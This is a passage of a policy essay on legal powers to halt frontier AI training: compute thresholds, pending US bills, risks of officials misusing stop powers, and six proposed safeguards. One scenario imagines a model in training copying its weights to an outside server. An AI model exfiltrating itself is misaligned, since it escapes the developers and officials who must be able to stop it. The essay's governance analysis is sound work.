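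A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time, because more of them can afford large training runs. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI's extrapolation is about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

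The lower rows of the table may exaggerate the problem. Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's newsletter describes one comparison in which replacing an older design with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If savings generally shrink at smaller scales, a capability that first appeared at 10^25 operations may take much longer to become possible at 10^21 than the table suggests. An official who lowered the threshold by formula every year could end up regulating harmless models.

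Lowering a compute threshold is justified if the law still targets the same danger. Officials should be able to name the capability that worried Congress and show that someone has reached it, or soon could, with less compute. The new threshold should go no lower than that evidence supports. Lowering it to catch a troublesome company or address a different kind of harm would be drift, even if the threshold fell by the same amount.

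The yearly adjustment in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave a great deal to one official's judgement. The FRONTIER Act's rule against lowering the threshold prevents one kind of drift but has a serious drawback. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years, and the commerce secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The draft treaty is more careful. It bans training above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24, so that inspectors can test what smaller models can do before anyone changes the limits.

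The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, because such research makes every threshold less effective. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. He writes that one way to enforce them is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A legislature could reasonably decide that the danger justifies this, but it should do so by an explicit vote, because it would be extending a power over data centres to cover what scientists may study.

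### Reasons to expect more drift

Few companies train the most capable models, and each model is worth a great deal. An official can get much of what they want from the industry by pressuring one or two chief executives. A steel tariff affects thousands of importers, some of whom will sue, but a single AI company may prefer to settle quietly.

Officials may also have to keep their evidence secret, because a description of a dangerous flaw can help attackers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to expose a weak case for a halt.

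Even public evidence can be hard to judge. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen criticises the bill's ban on systems with any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One such trait is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. People could argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly". Schlangen adds that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing systems. The bill would be broad from the start rather than widened over time, but it would still leave prosecutors and officials to decide which laboratories to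 pursue, and a government could use that choice to punish a political opponent.

People who favour controls on computing power have given similar warnings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of taking such controls too far. It recommends excluding consumer hardware as far as possible and reviewing the controls periodically. Excluding consumer hardware would be difficult if the threshold fell to 10^21.

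*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that controls built into AI chips could help a government watch and control the public. It cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a hidden way for officials to listen to calls. Barnett wants new AI chips to work only if their location can be verified. That would make smuggling harder, but whoever ran the system might also be able to switch off a company's chips without the company's cooperation.

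Barnett argues that governments should act before they have clear evidence, because nobody can identify the point after which they will no longer be able to restrain AI. He may be right, but his argument supports a loose trigger, and under one a judge would find it very hard to rule that an official had acted too soon.

### Perhaps nobody would use it

The opposite failure may be more likely, at least for an industry-wide halt. Stopping every large training run would leave expensive data centres idle and hurt investors and suppliers, and the companies could afford years of litigation. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby hard against restraint and thinks society may come to depend too heavily on AI to accept it. Governments also want economic growth from AI. In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating AI-specific regulators, according to Forkast. One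 of the hosts was Howard Lutnick, who had ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

Many American emergency powers go unused, and the delay at the Davis-Besse reactor shows that cost can also hold a regulator back. A regulator who knows that a halt will cut billions from stock values may keep asking for one more test. Pressure to act could come from inside the laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, but it describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

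The June order shows the limits of this argument. The Trump administration wanted AI to grow, yet it was willing to issue an order that mostly burdened one company and its customers. Anthropic had the money to sue over it but reached an agreement instead. Officials might therefore never dare to use such a law to stop all the leading laboratories in a real emergency, yet still use it against one of them for a doubtful reason.

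### Would governments improvise anyway?

Supporters of a purpose-built power can reply that without one, the government can still use other powers, such as export law. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter" and concluded that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Export law had already proved an unstable basis for AI policy. The Biden administration used it to put model weights on the control list, and President Trump rescinded the rule soon after he returned to office.

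Governments also have reason to prepare before anyone knows whether a halt will be necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. It argues that people who disagree about the danger should still want the option. A government that starts building this capacity in the middle of a crisis will probably use whatever statute is already available, as Roosevelt did when he closed the banks in 1933.

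The improvisation argument is strong, but it supports a new power only if Congress also restricts the old ones. Section 122 did not stop President Trump from trying IEEPA first. If a new AI law had strict limits and left export controls untouched, officials would be tempted to use export controls instead. The FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause is meant to prevent this, but it applies only when the government cites an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could strengthen the clause by extending it to any order that effectively stops a model, whatever the reason. But officials might then have no lawful way to respond to an unforeseen danger until Congress passed a new law.

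### Six safeguards and what they would cost

Suppose officials learn on a Friday evening that a model in training has copied its weights to a server outside the company, and the company refuses to stop the run. A useful safeguard must let officials stop it that night and still prevent them from using the halt for another purpose.

Automatic expiry has the best record. No power whose orders had a final deadline drifted far from its purpose, and a deadline would not hinder the use of a stop power on the Friday. But if the danger outlasted the deadline, the company could wait for the order to expire. Barnett notes that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so restrictions on an existing model might have to last for years. Congress could also give the law itself an end date, as the AI Risk Evaluation Act does for its testing programme. But if the two houses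 could not agree on a text, as happened with Section 215, the stop power could lapse while it was still needed.

Requiring legislative approval would prevent a president from keeping a halt in force with the support of only 34 senators. It need not delay an emergency response, because the order could take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. But members of Congress would have to judge a technical and perhaps classified claim while the company and its competitors lobbied them. They might reject a justified halt or approve a bad one out of party loyalty. Approval is better suited to slower decisions, such as changing a threshold. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could replace the definition based on 10^26 operations only through a rule approved by Congress, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket.

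Requiring independent technical findings would keep officials from confirming their own suspicions. On the Friday, waiting for outside experts would be reckless, so their finding would have to come after the order, perhaps within ten days. Ten days may be too short, since Barnett writes that tests often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to turn their results into a level of risk. Legislators would therefore have to specify what happens if the experts cannot decide. Ending the halt may allow a dangerous model to resume training, but continuing it would favor officials whenever the experts disagree.

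Of the six, a ban on fees would interfere least with an emergency response, because a halt works just as well if the government earns nothing from it. ECRA already forbids licence fees, but the administration collected a tariff on the H200 instead, so the ban should cover anything of value, including shares in the company, computing power and promises about unrelated models. It would need an exception for the actual cost of checking the danger, because government testers may need the company's computers to examine the model. Without that exception, the ban could prolong a halt that both the government and the company wanted to end.

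Published reasons would have helped in June, when members of Congress had to ask Lutnick for his evidence. But attackers could learn from a full explanation where stolen weights were or how to repeat a jailbreak. Officials could instead publish a short statement within three days that names the legal trigger and what the company must do to resume. They could give the details to a judge and the relevant committees. Even a short statement might cause panic or alert a thief, so the law might have to allow a brief delay if a judge agreed.

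Fast review by a court matters most to a company that has done nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go straight to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A law could require a judge to hear the case within a week and rule within two. The judge would have little time to understand difficult evidence, and a mistaken ruling for the company could be impossible to undo, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. A mistaken halt does damage too, but the company can resume the run afterwards. That is a good reason to keep the halt order in force while the judge decides, provided the wait is two weeks rather than 384 days.
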